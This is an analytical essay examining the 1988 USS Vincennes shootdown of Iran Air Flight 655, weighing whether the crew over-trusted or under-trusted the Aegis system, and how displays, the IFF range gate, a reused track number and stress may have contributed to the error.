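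No American ship in the area detected any radar from the airliner, although Singer wrote that it was broadcasting "a radar and radio signal that showed it to be civilian". The radio signal was the Mode III transponder code, and Iranian military aircraft had used Mode III as well. The code could still help someone who knew the local traffic identify a flight. An operator on the Sides remembered reading a Mode III code of 6707 and concluding that it was an Iranian "Haj" flight, as crews called the regular service across the Gulf. But the Navy had given its ships no list of such codes, so they relied on whatever notes earlier ships had handed down.

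The climb was the best evidence that the aircraft was not attacking. Fogarty called altitude "one of the most useful indicators" that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and an attacker would not normally keep climbing as it closed on its target. But Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away was still low enough to attack. The crew had good reason to doubt that they were under attack and should have given the steady climb heavy weight, but their readings did not clearly identify the aircraft as an airliner.

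### Whom the officers believed

The most direct evidence against the view that the crew trusted the machine too much comes from the force anti-air warfare coordinator, who told Rogers that the aircraft was descending. Crist, in an endorsement published with the US Department of Defense report, quoted him as saying he had come to realise that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had served with these people and thought them reliable, so he had "no reason to doubt them" when they reported falling altitude and rising speed at short range.

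The quotation needs some care because Crist was explaining why the officer's performance left "room for question", which gave him a reason to choose the most damaging words. He also printed them with gaps. The officer was describing something he had worked out afterwards, and he was discussing the reports of a descent rather than the original identification. Still, it is hard to read this as testimony from someone who deferred to a computer. He could have checked the altitude on a read-out at his own console, but by his own account he relied on colleagues.

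Rogers worked in a similar way. Crist wrote that the captain did not usually use his character read-out, because he thought his operators were better trained to read one. Rogers testified that "my confidence" in the coordinator "confirmed to me that the aircraft was, in fact, a threat". The captain depended on an officer who depended on petty officers, and only the petty officers regularly read the machine's output. Singer leaves out this chain and describes a crew facing a computer.

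Fogarty listed 16 considerations that Rogers remembered having in mind when he decided to fire. They include the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the unanswered warnings, the intelligence about the holiday weekend and the aircraft's constant bearing towards the ship. Four are explicitly reports he had received: a low altitude, a falling altitude, a rising speed and a military transponder code. The coordinator added six more, including that the track "was reported as an F-14". Neither man's list includes a label on a screen or a classification by Aegis. Both men had reasons to present their decisions as sensible, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them, so the lists are not conclusive. But anyone who blames faith in the computer has to explain why neither officer mentioned it, since it would have been a convenient excuse.

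One officer saw from Aegis data that the aircraft was climbing and called out that it might be commercial, so Singer is also wrong that nobody challenged the identification. This was the only spoken challenge on record, and Crowe noted that nobody else disputed the F-14 label. Rogers had enough doubt to hold his fire at 20 miles.

### The admiral's confidence in Aegis

The over-trust reading has better support outside the ship. Rear Admiral Less agreed at 0651Z that the Vincennes could engage, partly because of his confidence "in the capability of the AEGIS system". Fogarty listed this factor alongside Less's confidence in Rogers and the information on the admiral's own plot. Less had also made Rogers the anti-air warfare commander for the whole task force, so he was used to relying on the Vincennes for his picture of the air.

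Without a live data link, Less had little to check that picture against, and his staff kept the commercial flight schedules in a separate operations office. According to the Fogarty report, he considered that the ship had identified an F-14, that the aircraft was inbound and that he had told the ship to warn it.

Admiral Less's confidence in Aegis was largely justified. The radar tracked the aircraft very accurately, so he could have trusted a report of its range or altitude taken straight from the system. A report that it was an F-14 did not deserve the same trust, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types and the claim came from the crew. A famous system's reputation can lead people to trust everything its ship reports. That may have happened to Less, although Fogarty did not say so and did not try to separate the admiral's faith in the equipment from his faith in the captain.

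The admiral's decision does not meet the definition of automation bias, because no wrong output from Aegis led to it, but it does resemble the attitude Singer had in mind. Its effect on the outcome is harder to judge, because Rogers could probably have fired without the admiral's agreement. The rules of engagement let any on-scene commander declare a force hostile when the danger left no time to consult superiors. Singer's claim about special authority is wrong, because this rule applied to on-scene commanders with or without Aegis, and Rogers asked for permission anyway.

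### The F-14 label on the large screen

A more interesting argument is that a human guess can seem more certain once a computer displays it. The identification supervisor spoke to the room over a noisy voice circuit and, according to Fogarty's chronology, reported a "possible F-14". An operator then attached the tag "F-14" to the track on the large-screen display, which the senior officers shared. The tag could hold 24 characters, enough to include "possible", but the word did not appear on the screen. Anyone who looked up a minute later would have seen "F-14" with no sign of who had made the identification or how sure he was.

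Crist seems to have thought that the entry mattered. He wrote that the supervisor announced "mode II-1100, breaks as F-14" and that the crew entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14, "thus forming a positive, authoritative identification". His version of the announcement does not include the word "possible". If Crist had the words right, the supervisor had already dropped the doubt before anyone typed the label, and the screen only showed an identification he had already stated as certain. The published record does not show which version is correct.

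The radio warnings give a rough idea of how the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 spread, and they are better evidence than memory because the ship recorded them. On the military frequency, the crew first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft". About two minutes later they called it an "Iranian fighter", and by the time it was 20 miles away, an "Iranian F-14". But on the international frequency, another operator was still calling it an "unknown aircraft" at 20 miles. That may have been the normal way to address someone on a civilian channel. The operator on the military frequency also said that he had seen a Mode II reply on his own equipment, so his choice of words may have had nothing to do with the tag. The recordings show that some of the crew became more definite about the identification, but not that the screen caused this.

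A radio exchange with the aircraft carrier Forrestal shows how a shared computer picture can make one source look like two. The tactical information coordinator told the carrier that the track was an F-14, and the carrier replied that it held the track, which a listener could have taken as confirmation. But the carrier's early-warning aircraft never detected Flight 655 with its own sensors, and the track was available to it through the data link. The carrier was probably looking at information that had come from the Vincennes or the Sides. There is no testimony that the reply reassured anyone on the Vincennes, so the exchange only illustrates the danger.

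Cummings argues that people may come to treat a computer interface as a legitimate authority and feel less responsible for what they do through it. This is plausible, and it could apply to a label that a shipmate had typed. But there is little evidence that it happened on the Vincennes. The record of console actions at the command displays is missing, and Crist believed that Rogers kept his display on the gunboats.

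Crowe doubted that the label made any difference. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This argument is more convincing for Rogers, who had many other reasons to treat it as a threat, than for Less, who had been told of an F-14 and could check very little. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship could declare an aircraft hostile, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A report of an inbound F-14 must have made hostile intent easier to believe.

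Even if the label did influence people, it is not a clear case of automation bias, because an operator produced it, not Aegis. An officer who believed the label was trusting a colleague whose doubts the display did not show. A broader definition could include this, since the officer might have given the label less weight if he had heard it from a petty officer instead of reading it on a screen. But it fails the first of the four conditions, because the system displayed the operator's entry exactly as he had made it.

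### The stray transponder reading

The Mode II reading is the closest the case comes to automation bias. It came from the remote control indicator, which displayed replies that the ship's computers had not necessarily matched to any track. The identification supervisor saw the code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced what he thought it meant. The reading he relied on was misleading, and better evidence soon became available. The reply did not appear in the track's data in Aegis, and a second query by the tactical information coordinator produced only Mode III.

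He also gave the Mode II code too much weight. Fogarty thought the encrypted Mode IV was the only transponder code that could settle whether to engage. Crowe called a Mode II reply "only one piece in the puzzle", though he did not think the mistake critical. It was sensible to announce a possible F-14 because of the code, but much less so to keep treating the matter as settled when further queries failed to reproduce it. Crist wrote that the ship received the code only once, while Crowe accepted that there might have been two readings. Several other men recalled seeing the code on their own displays, but the Aegis data do not support those who remembered it as part of the airliner's track.

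It is debatable whether the reading was a wrong output. The device had probably picked up a real reply from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, which the supervisor connected with the wrong track. If automation bias requires the machine to be wrong, his announcement may not qualify. It is also unclear how much the reading created the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 and how much it confirmed it. Several of the crew thought they had already heard talk of F-14s, and everyone knew that the fighters had recently moved to the airfield. Under a looser definition, which counts any machine reading that a person takes too seriously, the announcement would be a case of automation bias.

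Automation bias would not explain much of what followed. The tactical information coordinator made the second query himself and saw the civilian-type reply, yet he remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. By then he believed a shipmate's report over what his own equipment had just shown him.

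## Whether the crew trusted the machine too little

The tactical information coordinator's faith in a shipmate's report suggests the opposite problem, that the crew trusted the machine too little. The best official support for this view is an opinion by Fogarty in the US Department of Defense report. After praising Aegis's performance, he wrote that Captain Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had used the ship's command computers as the "sole source" of his tactical information.

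Fogarty identified the military transponder code and the descent as two points on which Rogers's information conflicted with the data in the computers. Without those two false reports, the case for firing would have been weaker.

Fogarty's opinion is limited evidence that the crew trusted the machine too little. He wrote only that a captain relying solely on the computers "might" not have fired, and he also judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. The scenario is also artificial, because such a captain would have lost true information along with the false, including the unanswered radio warnings and the intelligence about a possible attack that weekend. Fogarty must also have meant the sensor data alone, since operators had entered "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14" for the track, and a captain who believed those labels would have had more reason to fire. Fogarty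 did not write that Rogers saw the sensor data and rejected them.

### Aversion, neglect and misreading

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated output in favour of human judgment when the output deserved more weight. It occurs only when the system produces a useful output and a person notices it but sets it aside. A clear case would be an officer who sees "friendly" on a screen, decides the computer is unreliable and fires anyway.

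Neglect of data means not consulting available information. An officer who never looks at a display may trust it completely but be busy, or assume that somebody else is watching it. An officer who misreads a display does look at it, but takes in the wrong number or connects the right number with the wrong aircraft.

Any of these can lead a crew to act against correct data, so comparing the data with the outcome can't show which one occurred. The difference matters because teaching a crew to trust the system more might correct aversion, but it would not help an operator who misreads a number he already trusts.

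### The claim that the crew rejected a civilian identification

In a 2024 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case in which "a bias against the automation causes harm". Much of their evidence concerns the Navy as an institution. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying each track, and the Navy warned them in training that the equipment could fail. According to a training manual quoted in the brief, IFF equipment may be working improperly, and crews must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes.

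The manual is weak evidence about this crew because the Navy published it in September 1991, three years after the shootdown. It is also an odd example of distrust, because a crew that follows the rule treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy even though the equipment may have failed.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft but that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". That wording is consistent with neglect or misreading as well as distrust. They add in an endnote that later research pointed to other sources of error, including the design of the Aegis interface and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief. Their source for the identification is Tingle's *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (2018), an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* that treats the case as a lesson in how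 to combine human decision-makers with their tools. They cite the Fogarty report only for the stress the crew was under.

In 2026, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin wrote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, without the earlier caution, that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew "rejected this output". The shootdown is the only real incident they cite of harm from algorithm aversion, and their only source for it is the 2024 brief, which does not say that the crew rejected anything.

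The record contradicts the first half of the claim. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and Fogarty's chronology never shows the system labelling Flight 655 as civilian. The only suggestion on the ship that the aircraft was commercial came from an officer.

Aegis did have measurements that fitted an airliner, and "identified" may be loose shorthand for that. The shorthand would do little harm if the crew had looked at those measurements and dismissed them, but the evidence that they did is poor.

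### What each person did with the data

By Crist's account, Captain Rogers relied on spoken reports and did not consult the data himself. That makes him mainly a case of neglect, in a narrow sense that need not imply carelessness. Crowe thought it impossible to double-check every report in the heat of battle and said that senior officers had to rely on their teams.

There is no sign that Rogers distrusted Aegis. He received correct altitudes by voice for most of the approach, and nothing in the published findings suggests that he doubted them. He held fire at 20 miles for lack of radar emissions, which shows that he would let a sensor reading delay a shot.

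The force anti-air warfare coordinator's neglect was more serious, because checking reports about aircraft was his job. He told the inquiry that he did not recall seeing an altitude above 11,000 feet. The aircraft passed that height about 16 miles out, more than half a minute before Rogers turned the key. If he remembered correctly, he did not look at the correct read-out after that. But his memory was unreliable. He also recalled an altitude of 9,800 feet when the aircraft was 38 to 40 miles away, and the recorded altitude was less than half that.

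His remark that data meant nothing to him explained why he had believed his colleagues, although it sounds like aversion. He did not describe seeing a correct altitude and disbelieving it. He was also handling the radio reports to the admiral's staff, and Fogarty thought that his combined duties had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. Neglect is the most likely description of his final minute, but nobody can prove it because his console actions are missing from the record.

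The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his IFF equipment continued to monitor the area around the airfield. He then mistakenly attributed a reply from that area to the airliner, which had already moved away. He believed his instrument too readily, so his error is not an example of distrust.

The tactical information coordinator made two mistakes and is the hardest crew member to classify. On the aircraft's identity, he came closer to aversion than anyone else, because he still believed it was an F-14 after his own second query drew a Mode III reply. But military aircraft also used Mode III, so he could accept the reply as accurate and still think he was tracking a fighter. He gave contrary evidence too little weight, which he could have done without distrusting the machine.

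Nobody knows what the petty officer saw when he reported the altitude. Crist reasoned that he could not have been reading from his display, since it would have shown the opposite of what he reported, and preferred the medical team's theory of scenario fulfilment. Fogarty also thought this likely, but he offered two simpler possibilities. The petty officer may have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have read the range instead of the altitude.

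The numbers give the second possibility some support. According to Crist, the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who mistook range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet would see that rate, because the range falls by one for every mile the aircraft flies towards the ship. The petty officer also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. But he had given a roughly correct 11,000 feet at 15 miles, so the mix-up would have had to begin later. If this explanation is right, he was relying on his display and misread it when he falsely reported that the aircraft was descending.

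Scenario fulfilment would not make him a clear case of algorithm aversion either, because it is unconscious. A person who does not take in a reading properly has not consciously chosen his own judgment over the machine's output.

Other men remembered a descent too, but their memories are poor evidence that they rejected the data. The operator who issued warnings on the military frequency recalled that the aircraft had reached 12,000 feet at 25 miles and then descended between 25 and 20 miles. But over much the same part of the approach, his recorded warnings correctly gave its altitude as 7,000 feet and later 9,000. He seems to have read out the right numbers and later remembered something else. Another man, who recalled hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet, had no altitude read-out at his console. Crowe noted that three others supported the tactical information coordinator's belief in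 a descent, but he was not sure they had reached it independently.

The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" did look at the altitude and drew a sensible conclusion. His warning reached Rogers and the force anti-air warfare coordinator, and this is the closest the senior officers came to rejecting a correct reading. But they heard only a colleague's tentative opinion, and there is no evidence that he told them the altitudes he had based it on.

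Something similar happened on the frigate Sides, which did not have Aegis. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as the regular flight across the Gulf and telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing this. On either ship, a correct reading could fail to pass from one crew member to another.

The surviving evidence does not clearly show that anyone aboard the Vincennes saw a correct output from Aegis, judged it unreliable and overruled it. Neglect and misreading of the data explain more of what happened, but they don't explain why the correct data were so easy to miss. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), looks for the explanation in choices about software development that procurement officials and contractors made well before the crew sailed, though he accepts that human error also played a part.

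### Whether the correct altitude would have prevented the launch

Even if neglect is the right word, it may not have changed the outcome. The two officers who reviewed Fogarty's work disagreed about this.

Crist thought the false reports of a descent had "a direct bearing on the decision to fire". In his account of what Rogers had heard by the end, he wrote "most importantly" before the reports of falling altitude, rising speed and closing range.

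Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake of all, but doubted that it settled the matter. He argued that Rogers faced six larger problems that he could neither control nor discount:

- The ship was fighting Iranian boats.
- The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield.
- It was heading straight for the ship and getting closer.
- It gave off no electronic emissions that would identify it.
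- Nobody aboard answered the warnings.
- Rogers had very little time.

A correct altitude would have removed none of these. Of the 16 main grounds for the decision that Fogarty lists, roughly ten would still have applied if Rogers had known both the true altitude and the true transponder code. Those grounds include the silence on the radio, the attack on the frigate Stark a year earlier, and an Iranian patrol plane that seemed to be in position to guide an attack.

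One of Crowe's six points, that the aircraft was heading directly at the Vincennes, is weaker than he made it sound. The aircraft's bearing from the ship stayed at 025 degrees while it closed from 47 miles to 34, as it would for something coming straight in. But the bearing had moved to 018 degrees at 16 miles and 010 degrees at 10 miles. On its recorded course of about 210 degrees, the airliner would have passed some three miles west of the ship, though that distance would have done little to reassure a captain who feared a missile.

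The two reviewers were partly answering different questions. Crist asked whether the false report contributed to the decision, and Crowe asked whether altitude alone would have decided it. A report can contribute without being decisive, and Crowe accepted that this one might have "further confirmed a developing decision to fire". He also wanted the air-warfare officers to check important reports in future, particularly any that arrived just as the captain was about to fire, which suggests he thought such reports could affect the decision.

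Hearing nothing about a descent is also different from hearing that the aircraft was still climbing. Crowe dealt mainly with the effect of the false report. Those who think the crew trusted the machine too little need the stronger claim that Rogers would have held fire if he had been told the computers showed a climb. His restraint at 20 miles suggests that he might have, but the correct altitudes he had heard earlier had not persuaded him that the aircraft was harmless.

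The timing does not settle the argument. If Crowe's estimate of 20 to 30 seconds is right, Rogers fired soon after the reported descent, which fits Crist's view. But by then the aircraft had also come within 13 miles, the maximum range of Iran's Maverick missiles, and Crowe thought Rogers had to act before it was much closer than 10 miles. The false report of a descent and the approaching deadline came at almost the same moment, so nobody can separate their effects. Fogarty's "might not have engaged" is about as much as the evidence can support.

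### What the survey experiments measured

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, reports an experiment that grew out of an earlier study. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and in the cities of China and Russia. Automation bias varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

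Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The clues were the wing's taper, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

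In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529, and 236 completed it in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

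| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets (516 rounds) | Public (1,592 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer ("automation bias") | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow the AI's correct answer ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The researchers concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

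The aversion figures are probably much too high. The paper describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the table counts 516 easier rounds, which is almost exactly the number in which the AI would have given any advice at all. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of rounds overall, or about 519 of these. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer only about half the time, or in around 260 rounds. The public sample shows the same mismatch.

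The table therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's answer. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched answers. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

If the totals behind the automation bias figures include rounds with correct advice, the figures understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the cadets still did better, with an estimated rate of 8.3 per cent against 18.2 per cent for the public.

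Cadets were about as reluctant to change their answers on human advice as on AI advice, which casts doubt on the word "aversion". They switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. How thoroughly the adviser had been tested had a larger effect, with cadets switching in 8.5 per cent of rounds when testing was extensive and 4.6 per cent when it was unfinished. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

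The experiment can't show how often people neglect data, because it put the advice in front of every participant who received any. On the Vincennes, the main question about the force anti-air warfare coordinator is whether he looked at the data at all. The experiment's AI also gave a direct answer, "friendly" or "enemy", while Aegis supplied an altitude, a speed and a code that somebody had to interpret. Every picture showed a military aircraft, so participants did not have to consider that one might be civilian.

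Participants in the experiment also heard from only one adviser at a time, so no one had to choose between a machine's data and a trusted colleague who contradicted it. The coordinator may have faced that choice without realising it. A participant's mistake could not kill anyone, whereas Rogers risked his own crew if he waited and strangers if he fired.

The closest parallel is the tendency to keep a first answer. Some of the crew decided early that the aircraft was an F-14 and didn't change their minds after the second query, much as a participant in an experiment might keep a first guess after hearing better advice. That could have happened just as easily if the second reading had come from a person.

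## How the displays and controls contributed to error

If the crew neglected or misread correct data, the way Aegis presented it may be part of the reason. An interface-induced error is a human error that would have been markedly less likely with a better-designed display or control.

To show that a display or control contributed to an error, an investigator needs to identify the design feature and a plausible path from it to the particular mistake, consistent with the evidence about who was looking at what. There should also be evidence that people make fewer such mistakes when designers change the feature. An accident inquiry can often establish the feature and the path, but evidence about the change usually takes an experiment, because investigators cannot repeat the events of 3 July 1988 with a different display. A recommendation to fix a feature does not prove that it contributed to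 the error, because a navy may sensibly repair a weakness that made no difference that day.

### Altitude on the map and the read-out

The large-screen display did not show the aircraft's altitude, which may explain why nobody corrected the tactical information coordinator's reports of a descent. If it had shown a figure above 12,000 feet, anyone who looked up could have checked the reports against it. The missing altitude can't explain why he began to report a descent, because his own character read-out gave the figure.

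Rogers might not have looked up. Crist believed that the captain kept his display on the gunboats. But according to the US Department of Defense report, someone had expanded the captain's screen to a 64-mile scale before the air engagement, so it could have shown both the airliner and the boats. It is plausible that the missing altitude helps explain why the report went uncorrected, but that depends on what busy men would have noticed.

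The character read-out showed altitude as a bare number in a list that also gave the track number, identity, grid position, course, speed, IFF codes, tracking quality, bearing and range. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier altitude or watch the number change. He could misremember the earlier altitude, or he could read the wrong number from the list, such as the range, which falls as an aircraft approaches.

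Cummings blamed the shootdown on this failure to show how the altitude was changing. The weakness was real, but it probably doesn't deserve that much of the blame. It better explains why someone would miss a slow climb than why someone would report a steep descent. Flight 655 was climbing at about 26 feet a second just before launch, so an operator who watched the number for ten seconds would have seen it rise by about 260 feet. A single glance at the right track would also have cast doubt on the reported dive. An aircraft that passed 11,000 feet at 15 miles and then lost 1,000 feet per mile would have been at 8,000 feet by 12 miles, when Flight 655 was actually above 12,000.

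The map may also have made the aircraft look off course. The large screen in front of the force anti-air warfare coordinator showed the airway as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide. Rogers found the aircraft's distance from the centre line suspicious, and a line with no edges would have encouraged that. But he said that his suspicion came from experience, because other airliners had kept to the centre. The crew had also drawn the line slightly west of the true centre, which would have made Flight 655 look closer to the centre than it was. Aegis let operators draw their own lines and shapes on the map, so the lack of marked edges was more a choice by the crew than a limit of the system.

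### The IFF range gate

The evidence linking an error to a design feature is strongest for the false F-14 identification. The identification supervisor sent his own IFF queries with a device called the remote control indicator, which detected replies at a distance set by a "range gate". When he selected the track of the airliner leaving Bandar Abbas, he had the gate over the airfield.

The track's symbol then moved across the operator's screen with the aircraft, but the gate stayed where it was. He had to move the gate by hand to keep querying the airliner, and he kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds without doing so. During that time, his indicator could show a reply from a military aircraft on the ground even though he had selected the airliner. The weather made this more likely through ducting, in which layers of air carry radio signals unusually far. By about the time he announced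 the code 1100, the airliner was some 13 miles from the runway.

Most of this account rests on recorded data as well as memory. Analysts used the data to work out how long the operator had kept the track selected, and Aegis never recorded a military code for the airliner. No recording shows which aircraft sent the reply, so Fogarty wrote only that an aircraft on the ground "could have" sent it.

The code has other possible explanations. A routine check in July found that one of the 16 phase shifters in the ship's IFF antenna had no power and another was slightly below specification. The investigators thought the damage was not significant, but accepted that the damage could cause occasional detections outside the antenna's main beam.

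Fogarty also suggested that the supervisor might have confused Mode II code 1100 with Mode I code 11, which an Iranian C-130 transport was sending when it took off. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, written while accounts of the investigation were leaking, objected that a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's. This objection holds only if the supervisor read his indicator correctly. The timing is a bigger problem for Fogarty's suggestion, because the ship's radar first reported the C-130 at 0654Z, four minutes after the announcement. The plane's transponder would have had to be on while it was still on the ground.

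If the range gate was the cause, the obvious remedy is a gate that moves with the selected track, since it would have moved away from the airfield. But Fogarty also asked the Navy to review how it trained IFF operators in the indicator's different modes. A better-trained operator might have moved the gate himself, so the design may not have been the only cause.

### The reused track number

Rogers came to believe that his crew had read out the altitude of a different aircraft. He explained this in interviews with Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, whose 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, sets out his account in detail.

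Each ship on the data link had its own block of track numbers to assign. The Sides gave the airliner the number 4131, which Rogers said was outside that ship's block. Aegis replaced the Vincennes's own number for the airliner, 4474, with 4131 without alerting the operators. The destroyer Spruance then assigned 4474 to an A-6 attack aircraft from the carrier Forrestal, and the British warship Manchester passed that track on to the Vincennes.

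By this account, Rogers asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Someone typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The read-out then gave data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The tapes support part of this story. They show that the track number changed and the old number was reused, and that a fire-control console operator selected the new track 4474 for five seconds in the minute beginning at 0652Z. The aircraft on that track was then 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots.

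That speed is the best evidence for Rogers's theory, because it is very close to the unexplained 445 knots in the ship's written report. The highest speed in the published chronology for Flight 655 is 385 knots. Two operators also remembered a descent at around 20 miles, roughly when the console operator made the selection.

But the theory does not explain the later and more important reports of a descent. The system dropped the new track 4474 forty seconds after the selection, which would have been about 06:53:45Z at the latest. According to Fogarty, Rogers was receiving correct altitudes until about that time. The tactical information coordinator, who made most of the false reports, remembered the number changing to 4131 when the aircraft was more than 30 miles away, so he at least seems to have known about the change. Anyone who read the whole entry for 4474 would have seen a range of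 110 miles. The published tape data do not show the A-6 descending. That detail comes from Rogers, who was speaking four years later and had a strong interest in another explanation.

Fogarty found that no "track crossover" had occurred on the data link, meaning that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This does not refute Rogers, whose complaint was about 4474, which two aircraft carried one after the other. It is also possible that someone typed the old number at the command displays, because the data from them are missing.

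Dotterway tested the theory by plotting the recorded altitudes against range. The correlation was weak (−0.293) with the five-second selection included, but almost perfectly linear (−0.997) without it. Dotterway took this as support for the existence of a second aircraft. The tapes confirm that there was one, more than 100 miles from the airliner. But the correlation cannot show that anyone mistook the second aircraft's altitude for Flight 655's, and the published findings do not record what the console operator did with the reading or whom he told.

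Changing a track's number without an alert and then letting another ship reuse the old number was an obvious source of confusion. It may well have caused the wrong speed, but there is much less evidence that it caused the calls of "descending" that Rogers heard just before he fired.

### The launch controls

A mistake in using the controls delayed the assignment of a fire-control radar to the airliner. Rogers had ordered a radar trained on the aircraft, and a petty officer pressed the button to request it more than 20 times. The system did not accept the request because the officer at the air-warfare console had not finished authorising it. The tapes show that the crew did not assign a radar until after Rogers had turned the firing key.

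The force anti-air warfare coordinator later said that the aircraft appeared to veer towards the frigate Montgomery after Rogers gave this order. He may have interpreted this apparent turn as a reaction to a signal that the Vincennes had not yet sent. The published findings do not mention anyone telling Rogers about the delay.

The delay made no difference to the airliner's pilot, who could not have detected the radar. The console officer's inexperience explains his mistakes at least as well as the button layout does. Only a test of other operators on the same controls could show how much the design contributed.

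### What "functioned as designed" meant

Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that it "functioned as designed". Yet he also made three recommendations about the system in the US Department of Defense report:

- The Navy should find out why the internal voice circuits had deteriorated under heavy use, and warn similar ships if necessary.
- It should reassess the large-screen display so that altitude could appear on it directly.
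- It should look for the best way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track.

The senior officers relied on the voice circuit for altitudes. The ship had reserved it for a few key stations, but others had joined, and witnesses said it was hard to get information across. Fogarty thought listeners might have mistaken the tactical information coordinator's ranges for altitudes. If they did, the mistake would have been easier to make because the circuit was crowded and people did not always follow standard procedure.

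Crowe went further and recommended "additional human engineering" for the displays. He and Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island in Virginia. He said that to their "inexperienced eyes" the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the vital data on the large screen, so that officers did not have to keep shifting their attention between displays, and he suggested that the screen show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending".

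A system can meet its specification even if the specification requires too much of its users. Aegis's radar measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the large screen was designed not to show it. Still, neither Fogarty nor Crowe wrote that a display had caused the shootdown. Both treated the changes as improvements worth exploring, and none of Fogarty's system recommendations dealt with track numbers.

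### Scenario fulfilment

The main rival explanation is that the crew's error was psychological. Fogarty relied heavily on his medical advisers for the idea of scenario fulfilment. In this account, the stray military code convinced the tactical information coordinator that the aircraft was an F-14. The aircraft kept approaching and did not answer warnings, which was consistent with an attack. Under stress, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Crist quoted the medical opinion that "the mind may reject incongruent data".

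The theory also had a social side. The coordinator thought the officer at the air-warfare console was inexperienced and a weak leader, so he began to take the lead. Fogarty wrote that everyone accepted the coordinator's reports. This could explain how one man's mistake spread through the room.

The crew's memories fit the theory quite well. Dotterway tabulated 18 altitudes that witnesses remembered. All those from beyond 20 miles were higher than the recorded altitude. Inside 20 miles, all but one were lower, often by thousands of feet. The exception, the tactical information coordinator's memory of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, was correct. Together, the 18 figures show a descent, although the aircraft was climbing steadily. Random misreadings would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

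The pattern does not show when the distortion took place. People who believed they had shot down a diving fighter may have reconstructed their memories afterwards, as some seem to have done with the figure of 7,800 feet. Mistaking range for altitude would also produce a false impression of descent, without any psychological distortion. Scenario fulfilment is hard to disprove because it can accommodate almost any error that made the aircraft seem more dangerous.

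Rogers rejected the theory. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, quotes a draft medical report that Rogers published in his memoir. The report calls it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would share the same misperception while watching their displays for a meaningful time. According to the draft, the crew also showed no sign of psychological illness and were ready for operations.

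This is weaker evidence than it appears. Roberts treats the doctors who wrote the draft as the same team that advised Fogarty, but they left the ship on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty signed findings that already relied on medical advice. The draft therefore came later, and its finding that the men were fit for duty does not show that they had perceived everything correctly on 3 July. The draft also assumed that five people had each seen a descent on a display, when some may only have heard someone else report one.

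Scenario fulfilment and interface-induced error are compatible explanations. An operator who has to work out a trend from changing numbers has more opportunity to see what he expects than one who is shown an arrow pointing up. The explanations differ mainly in the remedy they suggest, which is training for stress if the cause was scenario fulfilment and a better display if it was the interface.

### The psychologists' testimony

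Five psychologists testified for the American Psychological Association on 6 October 1988, before a panel of the House Armed Services Committee chaired by Les Aspin. Roberts reports that they concluded that "predictable failings" of human judgment under intense stress, compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown.

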